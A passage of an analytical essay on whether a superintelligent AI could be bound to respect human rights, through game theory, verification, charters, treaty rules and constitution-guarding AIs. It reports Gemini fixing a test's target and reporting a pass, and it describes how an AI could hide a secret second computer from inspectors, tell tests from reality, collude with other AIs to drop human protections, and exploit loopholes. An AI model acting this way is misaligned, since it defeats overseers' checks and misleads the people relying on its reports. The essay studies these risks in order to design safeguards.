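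Now suppose the second player is an AI so powerful that nothing humans do affects it. For the AI, cooperating means honouring humans' rights and defecting means violating them. The human payoffs are the same as before, but the AI gets 2 for honouring the rights and 3 for violating them, whatever humans do.

| | AI honours the rights | AI violates the rights |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
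| **Humans resist** | 3, 2 | 1, 3 |

Humans can no longer hold the AI below 3, so the folk theorem's condition requires that it get at least 3 in any equilibrium. It gets that much only by violating humans' rights every time. Even if humans submitted a perfect FairBot that cooperated only on proof that the AI would honour their rights, the AI would read the program, understand it completely, and still violate them.

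A little human power would make a difference. If human resistance could lower the AI's payoff by 0.7, to 2.3, the best bargain available to humans would have the AI honour their rights 70 per cent of the time, giving them a payoff of 1.4. Verification lets people use the bargaining power they already have, but it doesn't give them more.

In the earlier game, humans who can still withhold power can limit the AI's payoff to 1. A human program that granted power only on proof that the AI would honour their rights would therefore sustain the good outcome, in which each side gets 3. But program equilibrium assumes that the program people read makes every later move. If the AI can rewrite itself after receiving power, a program they have not read could make those moves.

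### Why real systems may be hard to read

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys how powerful AI systems might make credible promises to one another. She expects the AI systems that matter to be huge, untidy trained networks, more like brains than short programs, and perhaps no easier to read than people. They might even be worse than humans at recognising honesty in one another, because humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to living together, while separately trained systems might share very little.

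Advanced AI systems might eventually redesign themselves to be more readable if that brought them better deals. Leskelä therefore suggests that early systems could be poor at making commitments despite their other abilities, and later ones much better. Even then, an AI could secretly change something in its surroundings before it opened itself to inspection. For example, it could pay a contractor to build a second computer, give him sealed instructions to start it in a year, and then delete its own record of the arrangement. The AI's code would then contain no plan to break its word, and inspectors who read it would not learn about the second computer.

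An AI that knows a subject far better than its inspector can also hide its intentions within that subject. Leskelä's main remedy is a shared arbitrator, much more capable than any of the parties, that they build together so that none of them can secretly bias it. The arbitrator would examine each party and report whether it meant to keep its word. It would have no goals of its own and would leave punishment to others.

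It is unclear how much more capable the arbitrator would need to be. Leskelä points out that people still can't explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, even though they know how the neurons connect. The comparison is probably too pessimistic, since researchers don't know the strength of each connection in the worm, whereas they can copy an AI's weights exactly and run the copy. An arbitrator would also be expensive, and it would have to keep growing as the parties improved. They would pay for it only while the deals it made possible were worth more than it cost. An arbitrator far more capable than everybody else would also closely resemble a steward, so people would need a reason to trust it.

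A chain of trust is an alternative that takes less work. If system A can read system B because they share components, and B knows C well from dealing with it for a long time, B can vouch for C to A. People could perhaps join such a chain through an AI they understood unusually well. But confidence falls with each link. If each of three independent judgements has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 86 per cent.

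Leskelä's most encouraging conclusion is that promises to cooperate may be easier to verify than threats. Verification usually takes effort from both sides, and the target of a threat has no reason to help prove that the threat is serious. Simple automatic devices don't require the target's help, because anybody can see how they work. People would gladly help a steward prove a promise about their rights, but most of Leskelä's remedies depend on inspectors at least as capable as the systems they inspect, and she says little about promises from AI to humans.

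### What a weaker reader could learn

A proof does not require such parity. If an AI supplied a proof about its own program, people could check it as they check the proofs for packet filters. An honest AI that wanted human trust would have good reason to supply one, and to design itself so that the proofs were short. But nobody knows how to write such a proof for a large neural network.

People would then have to decide what to do without a proof either way. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled a small version of this question that had been an open problem. In their example, a cautious program defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate, and a trusting program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Both search proofs up to the same length. The argument goes like this:

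1. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other.
2. The same swap turns any proof that one program could use into an equally long proof that the other could use. Their searches therefore succeed or fail together, and the programs make opposite moves.
3. The cautious program never cooperates with a defector. So it must be the one that defects, and the trusting program cooperates and gets the worst payoff.

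The trusting program loses no matter how long it searches. People who accepted a steward unless they could prove it dangerous would make the same mistake. Requiring proof of safety would protect them better, but they would also turn away good systems that lack proofs.

Instead of proving how an AI will behave, humans could test it by running copies through millions of invented situations. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing can deter a breach only if the AI can't distinguish the real situation from a test. This follows from a result they prove about a player that can always change what its program does in the real game without changing anything the other side observes. In any equilibrium where each side submits one definite program, that player makes its best reply, as if nobody had inspected it. Hiding the difference from a superintelligence could mean convincing it that it had taken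 over a country when it hadn't, which would be very hard.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight hand-written programs, in which programs that earned more became more common. The programs had only partial information about one another, which came from how similarly they behaved. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was of a kind it would cooperate with. The table shows how much information the programs needed before full cooperation became an equilibrium, on a scale from 0 per cent (knowing nothing about which program they faced) to 100 per cent (knowing exactly).

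| Confidence that programs required | Information needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 48 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 100 per cent |

At or above these levels, every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. The eight short programs are far simpler than a superintelligence, so the exact percentages mean little, but the pattern makes sense. Humans needed 98 per cent confidence in the harshest version of the earlier game, which is close to the bottom row's requirement of complete information.

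### Language models that read and write strategies

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in this research by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models take part instead. They first tested whether the models could read strategies, using 239 programs from a public library for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model saw a program's code and predicted whether the program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperated.

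OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers had removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they had replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that used randomness were harder for the models to predict.

These are good results for 2025, and current models can probably do better. But if half of all programs were cooperative and a reader made both kinds of mistake equally often, 88 per cent accuracy would leave a 12 per cent chance that a program it judged cooperative was not. A hostile AI would also write its code to deceive a reader, which the strategies in the library were not written to do.

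In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds, after which the agents saw their opponent's code and the results and wrote new programs. They did this ten times in each run, and the researchers ran every pairing ten times. Some agents were told only to earn as much as possible, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped.

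The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only a moderate amount to exploitation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate which types would spread through a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, and so was one of only deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can gain by taking the other player's coins, the purely self-interested agents took over from any mixed starting point.

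The experiment is weak evidence that reading code produces cooperation. Each match lasted ten rounds, so a program could reward and punish its opponent without reading its code. The programs did most of their code-reading in the first match and soon relied on the history of play instead. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler over time and often ended up as variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat would not restrain a steward that could defeat everyone in its first move, because nobody would be able to retaliate.

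### A bargain among several AI systems

The outlook is better if several AI systems have similar power. They could restrain one another, and they might understand each other much more accurately than people could understand any of them. They could then include human rights in an agreement among themselves, even if humans had no power to enforce it.

Suppose five such systems each deal separately with the other four. A system gets 2 from a dealing if both sides cooperate and 1 if both defect. It gets 1 extra in total if it violates human rights. If every system cooperates only with systems it can prove honour human rights, a system that honours them gets 8 from its four dealings. A system that violates them gets 1 from each dealing plus the extra 1, for a total of 5. Each system therefore honours human rights, even though humans can't punish it.

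A system that shows rivals its code also shows them its weaknesses, which could deter it from such a bargain. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* shows that, in theory, a version of the folk theorem still holds if players can make both their promises and their disclosures depend on what others promise and disclose. A system could agree to open its code only to those that opened theirs and accepted the same terms.

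The more serious problem is that all five systems could agree to drop the protection for humans. Each would then get 2 from every dealing and the extra 1, for a total of 9 instead of 8. A program equilibrium only ensures that no system can gain by changing its program alone, and systems that could verify one bargain could just as easily verify another that is worse for us. They would therefore need some reason to keep protecting humans.

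Such a reason might be that some of the systems care about people. If two of the five refused to deal with any violator, whatever the rest agreed, a violator would lose 1 in each of those two dealings and gain only 1 from the violation, so the other three would do better to honour human rights. If only one system refused, a violator would lose exactly as much as it gained, so the other four would have no incentive either way. So not every AI needs good values, as long as those that have them also have enough to offer or withhold.

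The systems might also respect human rights as a form of insurance. An AI that could fall behind the others might favour a general rule that the strong never rob the weak. If it estimated a 20 per cent chance of falling behind and losing 8, the rule would be worth 1.6 to it, more than the 1 it could gain by violating human rights. But the systems could write a rule that protected only AI systems. People distrust someone who cheats the weak because they can't tell where he would stop. Systems that could read each other's code would know exactly where each would stop, so they might still trust a partner that mistreated only humans.

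Humans could supply a reason if they acted early. While they still control the chips, the power stations and the choice of which systems to build, they can make respect for human rights a condition of taking part. They can also have different developers train systems that insist on it. Leskelä suggests AI companies or safety organisations could set up a shared arbitrator at this stage. The main risk is that all the systems share a flaw because their makers used similar methods, much as two proof checkers shared a bug because one borrowed code from the other.

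The bargain would also have to survive changes in power. If one system became able to defeat the other four, they could no longer restrain it, and it could violate human rights without penalty. The others would have strong reasons to prevent such a shift, whether or not they cared about people. They could inspect each other's successors and agree to limit how fast any system grew, and humans would benefit from those precautions without having to enforce them.

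Leskelä mentions that transparent agents with precisely stated goals could instead merge, forming an alliance by combining their goals into one. The result would be a single steward that nobody could punish, and it would honour human rights only if its combined goals favoured doing so. Suppose five systems merged with equal weights, and three of them each gained 1 from violating those rights. The merged system would still honour the rights if the other two, which cared about people, together lost more than 3 from the violations.

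## Whether a guarantee survives a change in what its words mean

Whether a steward respects human rights because it wants to or because some device holds it to them, it respects them as somebody wrote them down. One right is enough to show the difficulty: no person may be confined without consent. Before anybody can prove that a steward obeys it, the drafters have to turn it into a formula. Let *a* be any action the steward takes and *x* anything in the world:

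for every *a* and *x*: person(*x*) ∧ confined(*x*, *a*) → consented(*x*, *a*)

In words, if *x* is a person and *a* confines *x*, then *x* has consented to *a*. The three terms also need exact definitions, and a careful drafter might choose these:

- person(*x*): *x* is a living human body.
- confined(*x*, *a*): because of *a*, a locked door, a barrier or a guard keeps *x* inside some space.
- consented(*x*, *a*): *x* is an adult of sound mind who knew what *a* involved and signed an agreement to it.

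If the steward proves the formula for every action before taking it, the proofs are valid, and nobody tampers with the checker, then the steward can never lock up an unwilling prisoner. That is a considerable achievement, but the steward could still do three other things.

The superintelligence could scan Anna's brain and run a detailed simulation of her on a computer with no outside connection. The copy remembers Anna's childhood and asks to leave. Nobody knows how to make such a copy, and philosophers disagree about whether it would be conscious. Or the superintelligence could talk to Ben every evening for a month, telling him nothing false, until he signs an agreement to spend the rest of his life in one building. Or it could stop supplying food, water and power everywhere except in Carla's town. Every road out of town stays open, but Carla would starve if she left.

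| | person | confined | consented | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unwilling prisoner | true | true | false | broken |
| Anna's copy | false | true | false | kept |
| Ben | true | true | true | kept |
| Carla | true | false | false | kept |

The theorem remains true in the last three rows, but the right is gone. Similarly, Terra's software made every exchange it specified while its users lost their savings. Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the property people want, the specification, the implementation and the real world, and finds a substantial difficulty in the gap between each and the next. A proof that the steward's program meets its specification closes only the gap between specification and implementation. The cases of Anna's copy, Ben and Carla all fall in the gap between the property people want and the specification.

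A drafter who has read about these three cases can write better definitions, but it is harder to deal with cases that nobody has thought of yet.

### Proofs of an easier statement

AI systems already answer easier questions than the ones people ask. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a January 2026 post by people who work in formal verification, describes a small example. They gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting routine and asked it to write a test that would check the routine on many inputs. Gemini corrected the routine, ran the test on the corrected version, and reported a pass. The same month, Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warned of the same fault in mathematics, where a model rewrites a statement to make it easier to prove and doesn't show that the two versions are equivalent.

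Sometimes the written statement is already too easy. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within an hour of the first post in the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that somebody first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct. The mathematician Terence Tao later explained that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, so the problem followed from a known result. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes him as saying that nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the solution within hours.

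Aristotle was not dishonest, because it proved the statement as written. The episode is still a warning for anyone drafting a charter of rights. A capable system that searches for the easiest way to satisfy a text will tend to find the drafters' omissions, and may find them much faster than the drafters would.

A good way to keep one statement from being substituted for another is to fix the statement before the prover starts work. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), one AI agent writes the statement and another must prove it without changing it. A separate program rejects any proof that has gaps or uses unapproved axioms. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) likewise describes training an AI against specifications that its developers have frozen and audited.

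Someone still has to check that the frozen statement is the right one. For a set of 68 unsolved conjectures, the research organisation Epoch AI took 50 of the formal statements from a public library, used software to write the other 18, and had the mathematician Tom Bloom compare those 18 with the original problems. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends the same division of work, with a human checking the question and the verifier checking the answer.

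A charter's drafters could likewise freeze its definitions at signing, so that a steward couldn't later redefine "person" to exclude the inhabitants of a city it disliked. Nobody would need to overrule the steward later, as long as it couldn't replace the checker.

But freezing a definition works best in mathematics, where a prime number will still be a prime number in a thousand years. If the drafters define a person as a living human body, Anna's copy will never count as one, even if everybody later agrees that it should. The frozen words must also apply to a world that the steward may later describe in quite different terms.

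### When the model behind the words changes

An AI plans using a model of the world, and its ontology is the kinds of things that model contains and the rules for how they behave. A goal that refers to these things may no longer have a clear meaning once the AI adopts a better model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as basic objects.

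De Blanc's approach is to translate the goal from the old model, O₀, to the new one, O₁. Let *U* be a function that scores every state in O₀. The agent looks for a map φ from the states of O₁ to those of O₀, then gives each new state *s* the score of its old counterpart, *U*(φ(*s*)). If the counterpart is uncertain, φ gives a probability for each old state, and the agent averages their scores weighted by probability.

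A good map should preserve the agent's predictions. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the answer back, and get nearly the same result as if it had used the new model throughout. The same should hold when it starts from the old model. De Blanc measures the total error in both directions and has a program search for the maps that minimize it.

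He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map that the program found in ten runs was roughly this:

| New cell | Old counterpart |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
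| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right end of the old corridor corresponds to the right end of the new one, so the agent goes to cell 5, as most people would expect. De Blanc admits that, with some stretching, one could also tell the agent to stop at cell 4, since the corridor is longer than in the agent's old model. His program also found several different maps that no small change could improve.

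The middle of the corridor is harder to handle. If the goal had been to stand in the old cell 3, the same map would give new cell 4 a score of 1 and new cell 3 a score of about a half. Anna's copy may be in a similar position. Its memories and speech resemble a person's, but it is a file on a computer, like a recording. A map could score the copy as half a person, but the steward can only obey or break a rule against confining it.

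The old cases can't show which translation is right either. Until somebody makes a digital copy, every human mind has a living human body, so "living human body" and "human mind" apply to exactly the same individuals, and any evidence from that period fits both translations. De Blanc's criterion concerns how well a map predicts, and two maps could predict equally well while one of them leaves the copy without rights.

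An unchanging proof checker doesn't avoid this difficulty. It can check that the formula follows from the steward's description of the world, but something has to decide which things in that description are persons. If the steward decides, it controls what the right covers without altering the text. De Blanc suggests that, before switching the agent on, programmers could define a goal in one model and have a fixed procedure translate it to a family of others. This would take the choice away from the steward, but the programmers would have to anticipate which models to include. De Blanc also describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

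If consent were defined as the steward receiving a certain signal, the definition would not need to be translated when the steward's model changes, because its inputs would stay the same. But de Blanc objects that the agent may manipulate such a signal, much as a Gödel machine might forge its reward.

### What contracts leave to courts and custom

Lawyers and economists have long known that people almost never write a complete contract, one that states what each party must do in every possible circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists several reasons. People can't think of every circumstance or describe each one unambiguously, drafting takes time and money, and whoever enforces the agreement can't observe some of the facts. Even a contract to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 probably omits what happens if a hurricane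 destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same reasons apply to the goals people give to AI. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes this argument about language models, which have far too many possible outputs for anyone to score in advance. The safety specifications in plans for guaranteed safe AI have the same limit.

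Human contracts work anyway, partly because courts and custom supply implied terms. Suppose a robot's designers reward it for each box it carries across a room, and a vase appears in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker paid only for boxes would walk round it, because she knows her contract has implied terms. If she breaks the vase, her employer may charge her for it or dismiss her, other people may criticise her, and she may feel ashamed.

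Adding a rule about vases would not fix the robot. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, and then nobody would care about a broken vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those same people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider writing a community's norms into an AI as impossible as writing a complete contract, so they want the AI to learn to predict how the community would judge an action, as the worker does.

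This proposal handles Carla's case better than the formula does. If the steward asked itself whether people would say it had imprisoned her, it would have to answer yes. It might also get the right answer about Anna's copy, if people had formed a view by then.

However, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the worker's common sense as knowledge of what society will punish. A steward that nobody could punish might predict that people would condemn it, but also that their condemnation would do it no harm. They recognise that outside penalties are hard to apply to machines, and suggest an artificial counterpart of guilt, in which the AI's own goals include a loss whenever it predicts that people would judge its action wrong. This would give an AI good values rather than bind one that lacks them. It would work without enforcement power, but only if designers could put the loss into the steward's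 goals and the steward kept it there.

People also leave gaps in contracts deliberately, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge decide once they know more. This is often wise and would suit a charter that has to last for centuries. But whoever fills the gap later depends on honest reports of what has changed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a strategic AI might withhold information that it expected people to use to rewrite its goals.

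### How easily an AI could win consent

A steward that cared about how people judged its actions could also change their judgement. The best evidence on how well current AI can do this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

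In the main experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted about something other than politics. The table gives the effect of each group of persuaders, including professional canvassers from a later experiment, compared with that control group.

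| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had paid time for research, and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead fell only from 6.0 points to 4.1.

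The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, those who made more checkable claims persuaded people more. Whether the claims were true mattered much less. People were also poor at spotting false claims, as the share of them in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether people felt their partner had lied.

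AI also moved people to act. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

These results don't show that an AI could talk Ben into lifelong confinement. The participants were paid volunteers with little to lose, and most people would give up an opinion about policy more readily than their liberty. But the conversations were short, and the models dated from 2026 or earlier. A steward could talk to Ben every day for years and would know him better than anyone.

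The study also shows how hard it is to define consent so that Ben's signature doesn't count. The definition can't rule out giving information, since consent to an operation is valid only if the doctor has informed the patient. But the AI in the study was persuasive because of the information it gave. A steward limited to stating facts would keep most of that advantage, and Ben's statement that nobody had misled him would be weak evidence.

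A better safeguard is to ask Ben again later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The charter could therefore require Ben to repeat his consent after six months without contact with the steward, and let him withdraw it at any time. This would be an improvement, because his consent would reflect a lasting preference rather than how he felt at one moment. But the steward would have to leave him alone for those six months, and somebody would have to open the door if he changed his mind. If the steward were the only one able to open it, Ben would depend on its goodwill.

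### Definitions that err towards protection

If drafters can't foresee every case, they can choose which kind of mistake to make. To err toward protecting people, they would define "person" and "confined" broadly in the formula and "consented" narrowly. A person might be anything with a reasonable chance of being conscious. Confinement might be any action that leaves someone with nowhere else to live. Consent might count only if the person gives it three times over a year, with an independent adviser present.

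These definitions cover Anna's copy and Carla, and they would probably help Ben. As far as a proof checker can apply them, they also work when nobody can overrule the steward, because the protection is in the text from the beginning. This right is so basic that drafters should probably accept definitions that cover a good deal more than they need to.

The drawback is that the steward would have to refuse many reasonable things. A patient with a dangerous infection could not enter an isolation ward tonight, because her consent would take a year. If somebody used a thousand computers to run copies of a violent man's mind, the steward might be unable to disconnect them from the internet. People would soon want exceptions, and whoever could grant them would have some of the power of release that Hobbes described.

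Defining one right broadly can also weaken another. If every digital copy is a person and every person has a vote, a steward could win every election by making ten billion copies of its supporters. Drafters could give copies liberty without votes, but they would have to make such a choice correctly for each right.

Even a very broad definition of confinement covers only the kinds of cases that someone has thought of. A steward could raise children to believe that nothing exists beyond their valley, so that they would never want to leave even though they had somewhere else to live. Whether this is confinement depends on what the right to leave is for, and a longer list of forbidden acts will not always settle that question.

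### Rules of interpretation for an AI that follows treaties

International lawyers have rules for such questions, and some legal scholars want AI to apply them. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that carry out their instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. A treaty written for machines to read can be far longer than usual, so drafters could deal with many more cases in advance. For cases the drafters didn't cover, the agents could use the rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969).

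The main rule is to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter should prefer a reading that gives a provision its proper effect over one that does not. This helps in Carla's case. A right to leave a town has no effect if leaving means death, so an honest interpreter would conclude that the steward had confined her. The rule helps less with Anna's copy, because the ordinary meaning of "person" probably excludes the copy, while the purpose of the right may include it.

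Under the convention, parties can also agree on special meanings, and interpreters must consider how the parties have applied the treaty since signing. Among many states, this later practice is good evidence of what the treaty means, because each state watches for readings that favour the others. A steward that ran a civilisation would supply most of the practice. If it held digital copies for twenty years and nobody could stop it, its conduct would begin to support its reading of the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that a treaty might give special weight to how other treaty-following agents apply it, so that their readings converge, but with one dominant agent they would converge on that agent's reading.

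AI agents divide work, as large organisations do. One agent might close Carla's nearest shop outside town, another cancel a water contract and a third switch off a power line. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that each agent may find its own act lawful even though the combined result breaks the treaty. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for judging the combined result.

The proposal gives a human tribunal the final say on hard cases. The agents would follow its rulings and use them to predict later ones. This should keep an agent from acting on what earlier writers on law-following AI call "radically unorthodox legal conclusions". The tribunal could also rule on hypothetical cases before they arise. For example, judges could decide now whether a digital copy is a person, while no steward exists to influence them, and their answer would become part of the frozen text. Ruling in advance is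 the proposal's most useful idea for people worried about a steward, because such rulings don't depend on anyone's strength after the transfer of power.

Later rulings on what a guarantee means need force behind them. *Treaty-Following AI* assumes that states provide the computers on which their agents run and can in principle stop an agent at once, so a state can switch off an agent that ignores a tribunal's ruling. If a steward controlled the computers, the tribunal could only advise it. Connecting every prison's locks to a device that needs the judges' signature would restore some force, but it would not help in Carla's town, which has no locks.

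The judges would also have to withstand the steward's arguments. *Treaty-Following AI* concedes that a very able legal reasoner might justify its actions so cleverly that nobody could detect the flaw. Legal argument consists largely of long written texts full of factual claims, and AI already outdoes expert persuaders in that form. Courts could set strict page limits, much as Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's messages, and hear an equally capable AI on the other side. Both measures are worth having, but a superintelligence may still persuade the judges in a single page.

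Replacing the judges with an AI interpreter, perhaps a copy of the original steward, would avoid some human weaknesses but would not solve the problem of enforcing its rulings.

### Honest disagreement and bad faith

Some changes of meaning are nobody's fault. Honest people would disagree about Anna's copy even after reading everything the drafters wrote, because the drafters never decided the question. A steward would not break its promise just by choosing the answer most of us reject. Courts regularly extend old rights to new situations, and the losing side often has a good argument.

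Bad faith is different because the interpreter chooses a reading for the result it gives. One sign is inconsistency. For example, the steward might hold that a digital copy is not a person when it wants to keep one on a computer, but is a person when it wants the copy's vote.

A cleverer steward would avoid contradicting itself, so people would have to look at the pattern of its decisions. If an honest interpreter were equally likely to favour either side in each of twenty close questions, the chance of it deciding at least eighteen in the steward's favour would be about one in 5,000. A steward that did so would give strong evidence of bias, but only if people agreed on which questions were close. The steward could also decide nineteen trivial questions against itself and the one that mattered in its own favour.

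A reading that favours one's own side can still be honest. *Treaty-Following AI* distinguishes the best reading, which a neutral judge would reach, from a defensible one, which a government's lawyer might advance. It expects that states will want their agents to take some account of national interests when several readings are defensible. That is tolerable when each side has an advocate and someone else decides, but a steward with nobody above it would be both advocate and judge.

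People could make bad faith easier to recognise by asking for interpretations early. At signing, the steward could publish its answers to thousands of invented cases, with a hash so that nobody could change them unnoticed. If it later interpreted the right differently in a case that closely matched one of them, everyone could see that it had changed its mind and ask why. It might have a good reason, such as a discovery about consciousness. If it didn't, people would have caught it acting in bad faith, but they could do no more about that than about any other breach.

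The two problems also require different things of an interpreter. In an honest disagreement, the steward wants to know what people meant and is willing to accept an answer. It could leave Anna's copy free until a tribunal had decided, follow the ruling even if it thought the ruling mistaken, and tell the judges about new cases before they heard of them elsewhere. Even a tribunal with no power would be valuable to such a steward, because the tribunal could supply the answer it lacks. A steward acting in bad faith already has the answer it wants, and would comply with an unwelcome ruling only if somebody could force it to.

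## An AI appointed to guard a constitution

A tribunal that commanded the police and the army would not need anyone else to enforce its rulings. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) describe how an AI could fill that position. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. With AGI, they argue, people could build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. The goal might be to keep decisions democratic, ban certain weapons or honour a particular religion. They claim only that such institutions are feasible, and they write partly to warn that somebody might build a bad one.

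In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill applies their argument to a constitution. His design has four steps:

1. Train an AI, the guard, to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the guard the power to enforce it. The guard might run the country, or engineers might design every military and police AI to obey the constitution and to consult the guard in disputes.
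3. Store copies of the guard's weights in many places.
4. Reload the original guard to check whether the AIs now doing the enforcing still have the goals they started with.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two framers of the US Constitution, to interpret it instead of relying on the Supreme Court. In the shorter version, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he adds that the ghosts' views would be "decisive".

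Rival countries could use the same method to bind each other. They would write a treaty, align both sides' military and police AIs with it, and inspect each other's systems to check that they comply. Finnveden and colleagues think building AI to enforce a compromise could solve commitment problems, such as the one Goldstein fears could lead to war between humans and AI.

### Preserving the text and the weights

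A constitution and a neural network's weights are both long strings of bits, so computers can preserve them in the same way. Suppose a constitution takes up a million bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping by accident in a year. A single copy would pick up about one error a year. Suppose instead that five sites each keep a copy, and once a year they compare copies and restore every bit to the majority value. An error survives only if the same bit flips at three or more sites in the same year. The chance of that happening to any bit in the constitution is about one in 100 billion a year, or one in 100,000 over a million years.

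More efficient codes give similar protection with less storage. Engineers can also protect calculations by running each part on several machines and passing on the most common answer.

These methods assume that errors occur independently. A meteor that hits a computer damages all its bits at once, so the copies need to be far apart. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their argument solid, and this seems right.

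Stored weights can also preserve much more than a text can. Nobody can find out what the Bible's authors would have thought about a new technology, because they recorded too little of what they believed. Drafters could spend years discussing difficult cases with the guard before giving it any power, and its weights would preserve what it learned. A guard trained this way would probably handle Carla's blockaded town better than a one-line formula about locked doors would.

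### Resets and votes

Error correction can't prevent the guard's own learning from changing its values. The guard has to keep learning about new inventions, businesses and crimes to enforce the constitution. If its values are stored in the same weights as its knowledge, much as the two seem to be stored together in human brains, learning may change those values.

The simplest remedy is to reset the guard often. Suppose each day's learning has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the guard's values. After a century without a reset, the chance that they have changed is about 3.6 per cent. If the guard returns to its original weights every night, the chance never exceeds one in a million on any given day.

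An AI that forgot everything each night could not do work that requires long experience, such as managing a ten-year investigation. Finnveden and colleagues would have less experienced copies of the AI supervise the investigator and test it repeatedly. These supervisors might not understand all its decisions, but they could block any that looked catastrophic. Nobody would then need to prove how the investigator will behave, which the Löbian obstacle makes very difficult.

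(Treating human minds this way would be a serious wrong, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that AI systems may matter morally too. If a charter defined "person" broadly enough to cover Anna's digital copy, the guard's own resets might violate it.)

For important decisions, several copies can vote. Suppose five copies each give the wrong answer in 1 per cent of cases, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies err together. The chance that exactly three do is

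10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.0000098

because there are ten ways to choose three copies from five. Four or five errors add very little, so the majority errs about once in 100,000 cases. A guard that made 1,000 important decisions a year would make about one mistake a century.

If all the copies share a flaw that misleads them in the same 1 per cent of cases, the majority is wrong in those cases too, and the guard makes ten mistakes a year. If only one error in ten comes from a shared flaw and the rest are independent, the majority still errs about once in 1,000 cases, and adding a hundred more copies hardly changes that.

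Finnveden and colleagues claim only that voting removes drift that is "effectively random". Copies of one set of weights learned the same things in training, so they are likely to share many of their worst mistakes.

### What the argument assumes

The design needs a guard whose real goal is to uphold the constitution. Finnveden and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably, but they suspect people could find a way with enough time and effort. They also think the guard's builders would face an easier alignment problem than most AI companies do. The guard would not have to outperform rival systems, so its builders could choose a slow design that is easy to inspect and spend years studying it.

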